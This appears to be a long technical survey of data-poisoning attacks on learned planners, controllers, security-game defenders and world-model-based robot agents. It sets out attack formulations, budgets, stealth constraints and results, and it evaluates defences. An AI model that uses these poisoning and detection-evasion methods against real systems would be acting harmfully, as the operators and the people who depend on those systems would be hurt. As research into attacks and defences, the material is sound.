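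Changing a transition can have a large effect. If the attacker alters the single "right" record in the two-state example so that it ends the episode, "right" becomes worth 0 and "left" is better by 1. If there were ten records of "right", altering five would be enough to make "left" better, because "right" would then be worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, which is less than the 1 that "left" is worth.

But an attacker who can change only transitions cannot force every plan. Suppose B gives a reward of 1 instead of 2, and the attacker wants the planner to choose "right". "Right" can be worth at most 0.9, wherever it leads, while "left" gives a reward of 1 immediately, so no change to the transitions can make "right" better. If every action gives the same reward, all policies are equally good whatever the transitions are, and the attacker cannot make any of them stand out. Rakhsha and colleagues give a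 sufficient condition for success, which roughly requires that sending the rival actions to the worst state would make them bad enough.

The optimisation problem is also harder when the attacker changes transitions rather than only rewards. The Bellman equation multiplies transition probabilities by the values of the next states. If only rewards change, the probabilities are known and only the values are unknown. Changing transitions makes both unknown, so the problem is generally no longer convex.

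Rakhsha and colleagues found that the problem is easier to solve if the attacker leaves the transitions of the target actions alone. The value of the target policy then stays fixed, so the attacker only has to make each rival action worse than a known value. This separates the problem into small convex problems, one for each rival action in each state. The resulting attack may make larger changes than necessary, because improving the target actions sometimes takes a smaller change than making the others worse.

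The paper also proves that the target policy beats all others if it beats every policy that differs from it in a single state. With two actions and 100 states, the attacker therefore has to check only 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ policies.

In a simulated chain of four states where the target policy always moved right, reward attacks succeeded at every margin tried, while transition attacks became infeasible when the required margin in average reward exceeded 0.85. The optimal reward attack took about 0.01 seconds to compute, compared with 3.3 seconds for an approximate solution to the general transition problem. With 100 states, these times rose to 0.8 and 157 seconds, while the convex special case of the transition problem took 1.2 seconds.

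An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), allows the attacker to change rewards and transitions together. The better choice depends on how heavily each kind of change is weighted and on how much the next states differ in value. In the two-state example, lowering the estimated reward for "right" by 0.9 has the same effect as making "right" end the episode half the time. The paper counts the second change as 1, since one probability falls by 0.5 and another rises by 0.5, so the reward change is slightly smaller if both kinds have the same weight. If B were worth more, the transition change would become the smaller one.

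An attacker who can change both therefore has at least as much power as one who can change only rewards. The reward attack is still available, so some poison exists for every target. However, the attacker is no longer guaranteed to find the smallest poison, and the defender no longer has a simple way to prove that a given budget is too small.

Both papers also cover agents that learn while they act, with an attacker who falsifies the feedback at each step. The guarantee is weaker here because such an agent keeps trying other actions. If the agent's learning method ensures that its average loss compared with the best policy tends to zero, so does the share of steps on which it departs from the target. The attacker doesn't need to know which learning method the agent uses, but does need to know the true environment. Later black-box attacks are designed to work without that knowledge.

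### When the learner is a neural network

Ma and colleagues' proof relies on a table in which each reward estimate depends only on its own records. A neural network shares its weights across all states, so changing one record can affect the predicted reward in any of them. The trained predictions are then not a linear function of the recorded rewards, and the attacker's problem is no longer convex. The attacker must again use approximate methods, such as the meta-gradients in Kinsey's attack.

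The attack can remain convex even when the victim shares information across states. For example, if the victim fits a linear reward model by unconstrained least squares, its predictions are still linear in the recorded rewards, so the attack is still convex. But the attacker may no longer be able to reach every target, because a model with only a few adjustable weights might be unable to represent any reward function that makes the target policy optimal. The regulator has this limitation because it can represent only quadratic losses.

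A flexible neural network may be able to represent the rewards the attacker wants, but training may not produce them. The attacker could compute poison as if the victim used a table and hope that the network fits the poisoned averages closely. Ma and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ by at most e, their Q values differ by at most e/(1 − γ). The difference between two actions can therefore change by up to 2e/(1 − γ), which is 20e at a discount of 0.9. For poison with a margin of 0.1, this bound guarantees success only if the network's fitted rewards are within 0.005 of the averages for every state and action. A larger margin tolerates larger errors but requires larger changes to the rewards.

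This calculation assumes that the network changes only the reward estimates. If the victim also learns transitions with a network, as agents with neural world models do, errors in the predicted next states can affect its choice of action. In a large or continuous world, the planner has to evaluate states that are not in the log, so the attacker cannot set their rewards directly. The poison may still work in these cases, but there is no proof that it will.

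### Controllers computed from recordings

Some engineers compute a machine's controller directly from recorded inputs and outputs, without first estimating how the machine works. Russo and Proutiere (2021) describe *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* as, to their knowledge, the first analysis of data poisoning against such methods. They mainly study virtual reference feedback tuning, in which the engineer specifies how the machine should respond once the controller is connected. From the recorded outputs y, the method calculates the error signal the controller would have received if the machine had already been responding that way. It then fits the controller so that its response to this error signal matches the recorded inputs u.

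There is no separate planner here, so the method resembles the simple joint model more than a two-stage one. If the controller is linear in its parameters θ, least squares gives

θ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀu,

where the matrix Φ depends only on the outputs. The parameters are therefore linear in the inputs, just as the table's reward estimates are linear in the recorded rewards. Russo and Proutiere prove that if Φ has full rank and the budget is large enough, the attacker can produce any parameters at all by changing only the inputs. Changing the outputs alters Φ, which appears inside an inverse, and makes the problem nonconvex.

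In the main experiment, the attacker tried to maximise the victim's loss on the clean data rather than aim for particular parameters. The experiment used a standard simulated transmission with 512 recorded time steps. For recorded inputs that were random noise, the table gives the share of 512 simulations in which the resulting controller made the machine unstable. The percentages in the row and column headings are the size of the change relative to the clean signal.

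| Change to outputs | Inputs unchanged | Inputs changed by 10% | Inputs changed by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.75% |
| 3.7% | 0% | 34.4% | 54.7% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 74.6% | 84.2% |
| 5.7% | 0% | 75.2% | 88.9% |

Adding random noise to the inputs within the 20% budget had little effect on the victim's loss, so the damage came from choosing the changes carefully. The attacks almost never caused instability when the inputs were intact, which suggests that protecting the input record is especially important.

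The results were different when the recorded input was a simple pulse. With the inputs changed by 20%, the share of unstable machines fell from 47.1% to 1.56% as the permitted change to the outputs rose from 1% to 5.7%. The victim's loss increased over the same range, so the attack achieved its stated objective, but the loss was a poor measure of instability.

At the larger output budgets, the varied input signal led to far more instability than the pulse, which also complicates the idea that poisoning is easiest where data are thin. A varied signal gives the engineer more information about every part of the machine's behaviour, and Russo and Proutiere's bound on how far poison can move the parameters is tighter for such data. But even a small move can make a machine unstable if it is in a bad direction.

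They also tried to force a particular controller, with every parameter three times its original value. With the outputs fixed, this attack is convex in the inputs, so in that respect it is easier to compute than the attack that maximises loss. But with the inputs changed by 10% and the outputs by 5.7%, the machine's response to a step command barely changed. Its frequency response approached the target only at low and high frequencies, and missed the peak in between. The budget was probably much too small. According to the formula for θ, if the outputs stay the same and the original controller fits the recording well, tripling θ requires roughly tripling the recorded inputs, a change of about 200%. The theorem guarantees that the attacker can reach the target with a large enough budget.

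Later research covers controllers that do plan. A data-driven predictive controller uses recorded data to predict the results of possible actions, optimises a short sequence of them, and repeats the calculation at every step. *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022) computes poison for such controllers by implicit differentiation, which Kinsey also uses for the planner.

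*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) presents a way to construct, without a model of the system, poison that is guaranteed to make the controlled system unstable. Guaranteed instability gives the attacker less control than making the system follow a chosen plan.

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, consider an attacker who can arbitrarily change the unprotected outputs in the recorded data. They prove that the victim cannot detect the poisoning from the data set alone, and that the unprotected outputs are of no use for designing a controller with worst-case guarantees.

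## Can an adversary poison the data through its own behaviour?

A poacher can change where a park later patrols by hunting in places chosen to mislead while the park collects data. Most research on this kind of deception concerns security games, a simple model of patrolling. Kinsey and co-authors have worked out exactly how far a single deceiver can move the learned model in one version of these games.

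### Patrols and poachers

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender has K patrols and more than K targets. The defender commits to a coverage probability xᵢ for each target i, and these probabilities add up to at most K. The attacker knows the probabilities, though not where the patrols will be on a given day, and then chooses a target. It earns Rᵢ if the target is unguarded and a lower amount, Pᵢ, if a patrol is there, so its expected utility is

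Uᵢ = xᵢPᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢ.

The defender has its own payoffs for each target and an expected utility of the same form.

Real attackers don't always choose the best target. The quantal response model allows for this by giving target i the probability

qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ).

The parameter λ (unrelated to the risk penalty in the portfolio problem) measures how rational the attackers are. At λ = 0 they choose targets at random, and as λ grows they choose the best target more reliably. The defender knows the payoffs and estimates λ from past attacks by maximum likelihood. It then chooses the coverage that maximizes its expected utility against attackers with that λ. This is a two-stage model whose predictor has one adjustable weight, λ.

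Suppose a park has one patrol and two valleys. A poacher who avoids the patrol gains 3 in valley A or 1 in valley B, and one who meets it loses 1. The park loses whatever the poachers gain. While collecting data, the patrol spends half its time in each valley, so a poacher gains 1 on average by attacking in A and 0 in B. If the poachers' true λ is 1, about 73 of every 100 attacks take place in A and 27 in B.

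### One deceiver among honest attackers

*Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2021) introduces the partial behaviour deception model, in which most attackers behave honestly, following quantal response with a fixed λ. One attacker is perfectly rational and chooses its attacks during the learning phase so that the defender later adopts a patrol plan that is better for it. It can't change anyone else's attacks, and it makes at most r attacks for each honest one. The defender fits a single λ to all the records because rangers in real parks usually can't tell which poacher left which signs.

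If the rational poacher in the valley example makes one attack for every four honest ones, then r = 0.25 and it adds 25 attacks to the honest 100. If it puts them all in B, only 58% of the recorded attacks are in A, and the park learns a λ of 0.34. If it puts them all in A, the share rises to 78% and the park learns a λ of 1.29. It can produce the values in between by splitting its attacks between A and B.

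Kinsey proves that this holds in general: the deceiver can make the defender learn every value in a certain interval, and none outside it. The proof rests on a property of the maximum-likelihood estimate. At the fitted λ, the average utility the model predicts for an attack equals the average utility of the recorded attacks. Let Ū(λ) be that predicted average, taken over the patrol strategies in the data. The ends of the interval then satisfy

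Ū(λ_high) = (Ū(λ_true) + r·Ū_best) / (1 + r),

Ū(λ_low) = (Ū(λ_true) + r·Ū_worst) / (1 + r),

where Ū_best and Ū_worst are the averages for someone who always attacks the most or the least valuable target. Since Ū rises steadily with λ, each equation has one solution. In the example, Ū(1) is 0.731, so the two right-hand sides are 0.785 and 0.585, which correspond to 1.29 and 0.34. The theorem assumes enough honest attacks for their shares to match the model's probabilities, and it lets the deceiver make fractions of an attack.

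The learned value matters because it changes the patrols:

| Rational poacher's behaviour during learning | Learned λ | Later patrol time in A | Its best expected gain per attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 attacks in B | 0.34 | 83% | 0.66 |
| No attacks | 1.00 | 72% | 0.45 |
| 25 attacks in A | 1.29 | 71% | 0.42 |

A park that believes poachers choose almost at random concentrates its patrols on the valley where it has more to lose. The rational poacher then hunts in B, which has few patrols. The poacher gets 0.66 per attack, compared with 0.42 if it had attacked the better valley from the start.

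However, the deceiver has little control over which plan the park chooses. It can influence the plan only through λ, so it can obtain only plans that are optimal for some λ in the interval. Here, those plans spend 71% to 83% of patrol time in A. The poacher would benefit most if the park abandoned A, but no pattern of 25 attacks will make it do so. By contrast, the attacker that Ma and colleagues studied can force any policy on a tabular planner by editing its rewards.

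### How the deceiver finds its best attacks

With many targets and patrol strategies, the deceiver has to solve three nested problems, as in Kinsey's attack on a two-stage model. Nguyen and colleagues also use projected gradient descent, but because the likelihood is concave in λ, they can compute the change in the learned value directly by implicit differentiation, without following a training run step by step.

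The planning step is harder because the defender's problem isn't concave. It might have had several equally good plans, in which case the derivative of the best plan wouldn't be well defined. They prove that the best plan is unique by changing variables, which turns the problem into a series of strictly convex ones. The deceiver's later choice of target also jumps as coverage changes, so they smooth it by treating the deceiver as a quantal response attacker with a very large λ.

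Nguyen and colleagues tested their method, GAMBO, on randomly generated games, using more than 3,000 games for each plotted point. In the main results, the games had 40 targets and the defender learned from five random patrol strategies, with 50 honest attacks against each. Deception substantially raised the rational attacker's utility and lowered the defender's, though the paper shows the sizes of these effects only as curves. The deceiver generally pushed the learned λ down to a very small value, as in the valley example. It gained most when the honest attackers chose targets almost at random, and its advantage grew quickly with its share of the attacks. GAMBO took about ten minutes to solve games with 200 targets.

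### Working backwards from the learned value

Kinsey's dissertation develops a defence that first appeared in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (2021), by Butler, Nguyen and Sinha. The defender assumes that someone has manipulated the data and asks which true values of λ could have led a deceiver to produce the learned value.

Sometimes only one true λ is consistent with the learned value. In the valley example, the poacher wants the learned λ to be as low as possible, so it always pushes it to the bottom of the interval. Each true λ has a different bottom, and only a true λ of 1 has a bottom of 0.34. A park that knows r can therefore recover the true λ exactly.

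In other games, the deceiver's ideal learned value lies inside the interval. Suppose it gains most when the defender learns 0.5. With the same attack values and r, it could make the defender learn exactly 0.5 for any true λ between 0.11 and 1.25, so the defender couldn't tell these cases apart. Kinsey proves that the possible true values always form an interval like this, and that both ends rise with the learned value.

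The search algorithm, RaBiS, finds each end with a separate binary search. It tries a candidate for the true λ, solves the deceiver's problem for that candidate, and compares the result with the learned value. If the result is higher, it tries a lower candidate, and otherwise it tries a higher one.

Real data add chance variation to this uncertainty. With 100 honest attacks at λ = 1, the number in valley A could easily be anywhere from 64 to 82, and even without deception those counts would give estimates of λ of about 0.6 and 1.5. Kinsey separates chance from behaviour by treating each attack as if it started with a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, a number below 0.27 sends the attack to B and a higher one sends it to A. At λ = 2 the cut-off is 0.12, so a draw of 0.2, which led to B at λ = 1, now leads to A. For any fixed set of draws, raising λ can only move attacks towards better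 targets, and the earlier proofs still work. The defender doesn't know the draws behind its own data, so it runs the search with several random sets (ten in the experiments) and takes the smallest interval that covers all the results. Kinsey gives no probability that this interval contains the true value.

The defender then plans for the worst λ in the interval. It chooses the coverage that maximises

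r × (its utility when the rational attacker makes its best attack) + (its lowest utility against honest attackers, over all λ in the interval).

In practice it checks a finite list of λ values. It also solves one version of the problem for each target the rational attacker might prefer, and keeps the best plan.

### Does the counter-strategy help?

Kinsey tested it on games with 20 and 30 targets and one patrol for every five targets, averaging more than 200 games per plotted point. The learning data again contained five strategies with 50 honest attacks each. One series of runs varied the deceiver's share of the attacks with the true λ fixed at 0.4, and another varied λ with the share fixed at 30%.

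The defender did significantly better with the counter-strategy, and the deceiver did significantly worse. As the deceiver's share grew, utility fell steeply for an unsuspecting defender but much more gradually for the wary one. Against the wary defender, the deceiver also lost utility as its share grew, because the plan gave more weight to a fully rational attacker. The estimated interval for λ widened with the share too. Kinsey again reports the utilities as curves, without stating the sizes of the gains.

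The search was slow because it had to solve the deceiver's problem again for every candidate λ. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of targets, but it reached the 100-minute limit on games with far fewer than 500 targets. The worst-case planning step took less than ten minutes on 500-target games.

The only comparison was with a defender who ignored the deception. Another option is to ignore the data and assume that every attacker is perfectly rational. For the valleys, with 100 honest and 25 rational attacks after the park has fixed its plan, the expected losses are:

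| Park's method | Patrol time in A | Loss per honest attack | Loss per rational attack | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the poisoned data | 83% | 0.40 | 0.66 | 56 |
| Infer λ = 1, then use Kinsey's plan | 69% | 0.31 | 0.39 | 41 |
| Ignore the data | 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 42 |

The counter-strategy removes most of the harm here, but so does discarding the data. The difference between them might be larger in games where the two sides' payoffs aren't opposites, or where honest attackers are less rational, but the published experiments don't settle this.

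They also give the defender favourable conditions. The simulated honest attackers followed exactly the quantal response model that the defender was fitting, which real poachers may not. Kinsey also rejected samples of honest attacks that differed too much from the model's predictions, to keep outliers from disrupting the search. If that filter applied to the defender's training data, it removed some of the unrepresentative samples that a real park would have to learn from.

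### What if the defender knows less?

The defender needs to know r, the number of deceptive attacks per honest one, but a park that can't tell poachers apart has no obvious way to measure it. In the valley example, a park that assumed one deceptive attack for every ten honest ones would infer a λ of 0.59 instead of 1, and its plan would let the rational poacher gain 0.49 per attack. If it assumed one for every two, it would infer a λ of 1.97 and limit the rational poacher's gain to 0.33, but it would lose slightly more to honest poachers. In this game, overestimating the threat is safer than underestimating it. Kinsey leaves open whether a defender could estimate the deceiver's power by comparing new data with old, and what guarantees would be possible if it did.

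The defence also assumes that the deceiver expects a naive defender. Kinsey justifies this by citing evidence that people reason only a few steps ahead, and the difficulty of computing a full equilibrium. A deceiver who foresaw the counter-strategy would have no better option in the valley example, because a lower learned λ still leads the park to infer a lower true λ. But the theorem RaBiS relies on doesn't cover such a deceiver in general.

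The assumption that payoffs are known limits the deceiver more than any other. If the park knows that poachers value A more than B, the poachers can only make themselves look more or less careful in choosing A. If the park has to learn what they value, a poacher could pretend to prefer B and draw the patrols there. *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* studies this kind of deception, in which attackers pretend to have different payoffs. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, found that it normally leads the defender to a maximin strategy, the plan that is best if the attacker always does whatever hurts the defender most. The defender could have computed that plan without any information about the attacker's payoffs, and so gains nothing by learning. But the plan guarantees a minimum utility, which limits the damage.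 *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* shows for a broader class of games that a carefully designed strategy can reduce the loss from deception.

Finally, the model has one learning phase, after which the defender keeps its plan for a long time. The deceiver's objective counts only what it gains under that plan. In the valley example, the poacher forgoes 25 in gains by making its 25 attacks in B and recovers 0.24 per attack afterwards, so deception leaves it better off only after a little more than 100 further attacks. If the park updated its model sooner, the poacher would lose by deceiving. It would also have to hide its rational behaviour again in every round, because its profitable attacks would become new training data.

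Kinsey suggests that the same model could be used for repeated games in which the attacker deceives in every round except the last. *The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022) studies an attacker who coordinates attacks over many time steps. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues) considers repeated play in which the attacker has private information about itself. The interval theorem for the single-λ model has no counterpart in either setting that would let a defender reuse RaBiS unchanged.

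### When the defender is deceiving too

In the feature deception problem, a defender learns from past attacks how to mislead an attacker. *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (Shi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a computer network. An intruder probes the machines, sees features such as the operating system and open ports, and chooses a machine to attack. The defender wants important machines to look unattractive and decoys to look tempting. It can alter what the intruder sees, for example by making a Linux server look like a Windows machine, but each change uses resources and some aren't believable.

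To do this it has to know the intruder's preferences. Shi and colleagues suppose that machine i attracts attacks in proportion to

exp(Σₖ wₖxᵢₖ),

where xᵢₖ is the visible value of feature k and wₖ is the weight the intruder gives it. This has the same form as quantal response, but with a separate weight for every feature. If two machines differ only in that one appears to run Windows, the weight on Windows is the logarithm of the ratio of attacks on them. An intruder with a true weight of 1 who controls one attack in five could lower the estimate to 0.34, exactly as in the valley example.

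The intruder could distort several weights independently by behaving differently towards different sets of machines. For example, it might attack Linux decoys while the defender is learning, so that the defender later disguises its most valuable servers as Windows machines, which the intruder prefers to attack. A model with more weights therefore gives a deceiver finer control over the final decision than a model with a single λ.

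Shi and colleagues prove that the defender can tolerate a small amount of this. Suppose that without poisoning it has enough data to learn every machine's attractiveness to within a factor of 1 + ε. If the intruder changes at most a share

ερ / (4αm)

of the records for each arrangement of features, the defender can still learn it to within a factor of 1 + 3ε. Here m is the number of features, ρ is the smallest probability with which the intruder attacks any machine, and α depends on how well the arrangements separate the effects of the features. A defender who can choose the arrangements can keep α at or below 1.

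The tolerable share is tiny in practice. With 20 machines, ρ can't exceed 0.05. For five features, ε = 0.1 and α = 1, the formula gives 0.00025, or one record in 4,000. Learning may well still work with more poison than that, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition. The theorem also covers only the learned preferences. A small error in them could still change which disguise looks best if two were nearly tied.

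### Poisoning through a peer

An attacker can also shape a victim's experience by controlling another agent that the victim works with or competes against. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies a victim that learns the best response to its peer's behaviour. The attacker changes how the peer acts during training without altering the rewards or the environment's rules. If the victim learns from a log, the attacker can have the peer misbehave during recording.

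Suppose the victim earns 1 whenever it moves in the same direction as its peer, and the peer normally always goes left. To make the victim prefer right by a margin of 0.1, the peer needs to go right only 55% of the time. But if the victim also earned an unconditional 2 for going left, nothing the peer did could make going right the better choice.

The attacker looks for the smallest change to the peer's normal behaviour that makes every nearly optimal policy of the victim match the target policy in all the states it visits. Deciding whether any such change exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. This question is easy for reward poisoning, because an attacker who can change rewards without limit can always force the target policy. The problem is hard here because the peer's actions affect both the victim's rewards and the states the pair will reach.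 It becomes easy to solve if the peer's actions don't affect which states come next and the victim's target policy visits every state.

The first of two algorithms in the paper exploits this easy case. It treats the frequency of each state as fixed, solves the resulting convex problem for a small change in the peer's behaviour, recalculates the frequencies and repeats. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on a navigation task with nine states and on a warehouse task. In the warehouse, the victim decides how much stock to buy and the peer controls demand, which normally takes each whole number from 0 to 9 with equal probability. The attack aimed to make the victim top up its stock to seven items and buy nothing if it had more. The algorithm generally found successful attacks that changed the peer's behaviour much less than a simple hand-written attack did. Large steps made the search unreliable,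 especially in the warehouse. Attacks were also harder when the victim optimised less exactly or when the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time.

For continuous worlds, the paper uses neural networks and penalises the attacker for missing the target instead of requiring it to force the target. The attacker trains a copy of the victim alongside the peer, then tests the finished peer on newly trained victims. In two games where the agents move towards a goal, on a line or in a plane, the method mostly came closer to the target than hand-written attacks did when the penalty was large. In the plane, however, the victims' action probabilities stayed more than half the scale's maximum distance from the target, so the attacker only partly controlled their behaviour.

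## Can poisoned data steer agents that plan with a learned world model?

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions. Robots and game-playing programs can use one to predict the results of actions before taking them. Ma and colleagues' guarantee for planners that learn from a table does not cover neural networks, so the evidence here comes from experiments. By October 2026, experiments had shown that poisoned data can make a planner that uses a world model perform worse. No one appears to have shown that an attacker who changes only data can make the planner take a specific action the attacker has chosen in advance.

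### Planning by simulation

An agent that plans with a world model repeats four steps each time it has to act.

1. An encoder turns the current observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called the latent state.
2. The planner draws many candidate sequences of actions, and the dynamics model predicts the latent states that each sequence would lead to.
3. The planner scores each simulated future, keeps the best sequences, draws new candidates close to them and repeats this a few times.
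4. The agent carries out only the first action of the winning sequence. It then observes the result and plans again.

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attack TD-MPC2, an agent that considers 512 three-action sequences at a time. It scores each sequence by summing the predicted rewards, with later ones discounted, and adding an estimate of the final state's value. They also attack DINO-WM, which scores a sequence by how close its predicted final state is to a goal image.

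Some agents use a world model without searching at decision time. Dreamer, for example, trains a policy on simulated futures, and the policy then outputs each action directly. At run time, Dreamer resembles the simple joint model more than a two-stage one.

A small error in the learned dynamics can change the chosen action. For example, a robot at position 0 has to get as close as possible to position 10, with either three moves of 3 or three moves of 4. The first plan ends at 9 and the second at 12, so a robot with an accurate model chooses the first. If poisoned data makes the model underestimate every movement by 5%, the predicted end points become 8.55 and 11.4. The second plan now appears closer, missing by 1.4 rather than 1.45, so the robot begins with a move of 4.

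The planner only compares predicted futures, so the margin between the best plan and the runner-up again protects the decision. Errors in the dynamics help the attacker further because they accumulate, as each prediction starts from the previous one. In the example, the prediction for the smaller moves is off by 0.15 after one move and by 0.45 after three. Replanning after each move lets the robot correct its position, but it still uses the same faulty model.

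Poison can work through any learned part of this process. The encoder may misrepresent the situation, the dynamics model may predict the wrong consequences, and the reward or value estimates may score them wrongly. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the ranking of simulated futures as something to protect in its own right. The TRAP attack also targets this ranking, but it does so at run time with a patch in the camera image and doesn't alter the training data.

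### Four attacks with different access

Besides Hu and colleagues, one other group limits the attacker to changing data. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, study a supplier of robot recordings who alters the video frames. In *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) and *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the attackers have much more power because they train the world model and then distribute it.

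| Study | What the attacker changes | Share of data changed | Does the attacker name a target action? | How the victim chooses actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Recorded outcomes in the data used to update a world model | 10% in the main tests | No | Planner |
| Rathbun and colleagues | Video frames fed into a finished world model | 5% or 25% of starting states | Yes | Policy trained inside the world model |
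| Riaño and colleagues | The world model's weights, before release | None of the victim's data | Yes | Planner or policy |
| Huang and colleagues | The world model's weights, before release | None of the victim's data; 30% of the attacker's own second-stage data contains the trigger | Yes | Planner or policy |

Someone who trains the model can choose the loss function as well as the data, so they can directly train the model to rank futures the way they want. Success with that much control is weak evidence of what poisoned data alone could achieve. All four groups tested their attacks only on simulated tasks or generated video, not on a physical robot.

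### Poisoning the data that update a model

Hu and colleagues consider a developer who trains a world model on a large data set and later updates it with recordings from robots in use. The attacker has access to those recordings. In the main tests, the model had already learned from a million clean transitions, and the developer fine-tuned it on 5,000 more. The attacker could replace the recorded next state in up to 500 of these, but could not change the starting states, actions or rewards. The attacker also knew the model's weights and the fine-tuning loss, and could collect its own clean data.

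Computing the poison through the whole fine-tuning run and the planner would take too much computation, so Hu and colleagues split the problem in two. They first look for a harmful world model, without asking what data would produce it. The search minimises

(the agent's real return when it plans with the model) + λ × (the model's prediction error),

where λ sets how accurate the model has to remain. The agent should do badly in the real environment while believing that it is doing well. To find such a model, the attacker has to know how a change in the predictions alters the return that the agent imagines. For a model that gives probabilities P, the paper derives this as

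∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)) ∇ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ].

According to the formula, making a transition more probable raises the imagined return in proportion to the reward and future value that follow it. The formula therefore shows which false predictions would make a bad plan look attractive. The attacker also needs the agent's policy to remain optimal for the false model as that model changes. To avoid differentiating an optimum, the method penalizes any gap between the policy's imagined return and the best available return, which it estimates by improving the policy for 30 steps.

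In the second stage, the attacker looks for data that will move the victim towards the harmful model. Koh and colleagues' KKT attack also involves choosing the weights before the data. The attacker here picks the records that disagree most with the harmful model and adjusts their next states until the training gradient points towards that model. This technique comes from Witches' Brew, which Kinsey had suggested trying on systems with planners. A penalty keeps each change close to the size of the clean model's ordinary prediction errors. On a desktop computer with one graphics processor, the search for a harmful model took one or two hours and the poisoning about ten minutes.

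Both gradients are calculated at the victim's starting weights, so the match may get worse as fine-tuning proceeds. In one test with 30% of the records poisoned, the distance between the victim's predictions and the harmful model's fell only from 0.15 to 0.11.

### How much performance the planner lost

The table gives average returns for five of the twelve main tasks. One comparison attack uses the same method but targets randomly altered predictions instead of a harmful model. The last column gives the returns if the attacker could install the harmful model directly.

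| Task | No attack | Poison aimed at random predictions | Poison aimed at the harmful model | Harmful model installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Robot arm pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| Robot arm playing football | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |

Across the twelve tasks, the poison reduced the return by 4% to 25%. It usually did more damage than the random version, a comparison that Kinsey's experiments lacked. But the random version did more damage on two tasks, including pushing, so working out a harmful model first does not consistently help. On most tasks, installing the harmful model directly did far more damage than the poison, which suggests that the attack is often limited by how much 500 altered records can change the learned model.

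These results come from settings that favour concealment. When Hu and colleagues relaxed the penalty on large changes in the walking task, poisoning 1% of the records had almost no effect (an average return of 844), but poisoning 10% cut the return to 521 and poisoning 30% cut it to 242. The return at 10% varied widely between episodes (a standard deviation of 332), so the robot sometimes walked nearly normally. Adding clean data weakened the attack only slowly. When the same 500 poisoned records made up 2% of a data set of 25,000, the return was still 679.

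How far ahead the planner looks also matters. Poison reduced the walking return from 855 to 594 with three-step plans and from 687 to 49 with six-step plans. Hu and colleagues describe the attack as slightly less effective at longer horizons, but that fits only the nine-step plans, where the clean agent was already failing. The six-step result is consistent with false predictions building up over the simulated steps.

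The attack also worked on DINO-WM. Poisoning 15% of the records lowered its success rate at pushing a block into place from 92% to 77%.

The attack would probably be harder in practice than in the main tests, where the attacker directly edits latent states, the numbers the encoder produces. A real log is more likely to hold images or sensor readings, so an attacker would need to find an observation that the encoder turns into the desired numbers. In a preliminary test, Hu and colleagues poisoned raw observations, using a different model from the victim's to prepare them. Average returns on two tasks fell by 19% and 18%, but returns varied so much between episodes that the size of the effect is uncertain.

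The attacker never tries to make the planner take a particular action. Hu and colleagues point out that there may be no world model close to the truth that would lead the planner to adopt the specific bad policy an attacker wants. Rakhsha and colleagues found a related limit for simpler planners, where an attacker who can change only transitions cannot force some policies. But a harmful model only has to make the planner choose some bad plan, and there are usually many.

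### Defences against poisoned updates

Hu and colleagues tested defences before, during and after fine-tuning. One check before fine-tuning measures how far each recorded outcome lies from the clean model's prediction. On the walking task, the average relative deviation was 0.090 for both the clean and the poisoned data. Another check adds up unusually large errors along each recording, so that many small changes could together raise an alarm. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, it scored 0.51 on the pushing task and 0.52 on walking. Against a less cautious attack on pushing, it scored 0.86.

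TRIM, the defence used during fine-tuning, made matters worse, lowering the walking return from 521 to 183. TRIM discards the records that the model predicts worst, here 20% of them, on the assumption that they include the poison. Hu and colleagues suspect that it discarded clean records because the poisoned ones had been designed to look ordinary. Poison would then make up a larger share of the remaining data.

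After fine-tuning, a developer can compare the model's predictions with what actually happens. This gave a clearer signal on some tasks, such as pushing, where the relative prediction error rose from 0.080 to 0.171. But by then the agent is already acting on the poisoned model.

A simpler check would also detect the main attack. In a recording stored in order, the next state of one record is the starting state of the following record. The attacker changes only the next state, so a developer who compared the two would find a mismatch. Hu and colleagues therefore tested a version that changes both copies. With 5% of the records poisoned, it reduced the walking return from 868 to 784, so the check makes the attack harder but does not stop it.

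### Recordings that mislead only inside a world model

Collecting robot demonstrations is expensive, so developers have begun to use world models to generate more training data from the recordings they have. Rathbun and colleagues attack this process. Their attacker sells recordings of safe behaviour that would train a safe robot if the buyer used them directly. The attacker made small changes to the video frames, calculated from the gradients of the world model it expects the buyer to use. The buyer's world model is never poisoned, but it generates misleading data from the altered frames.

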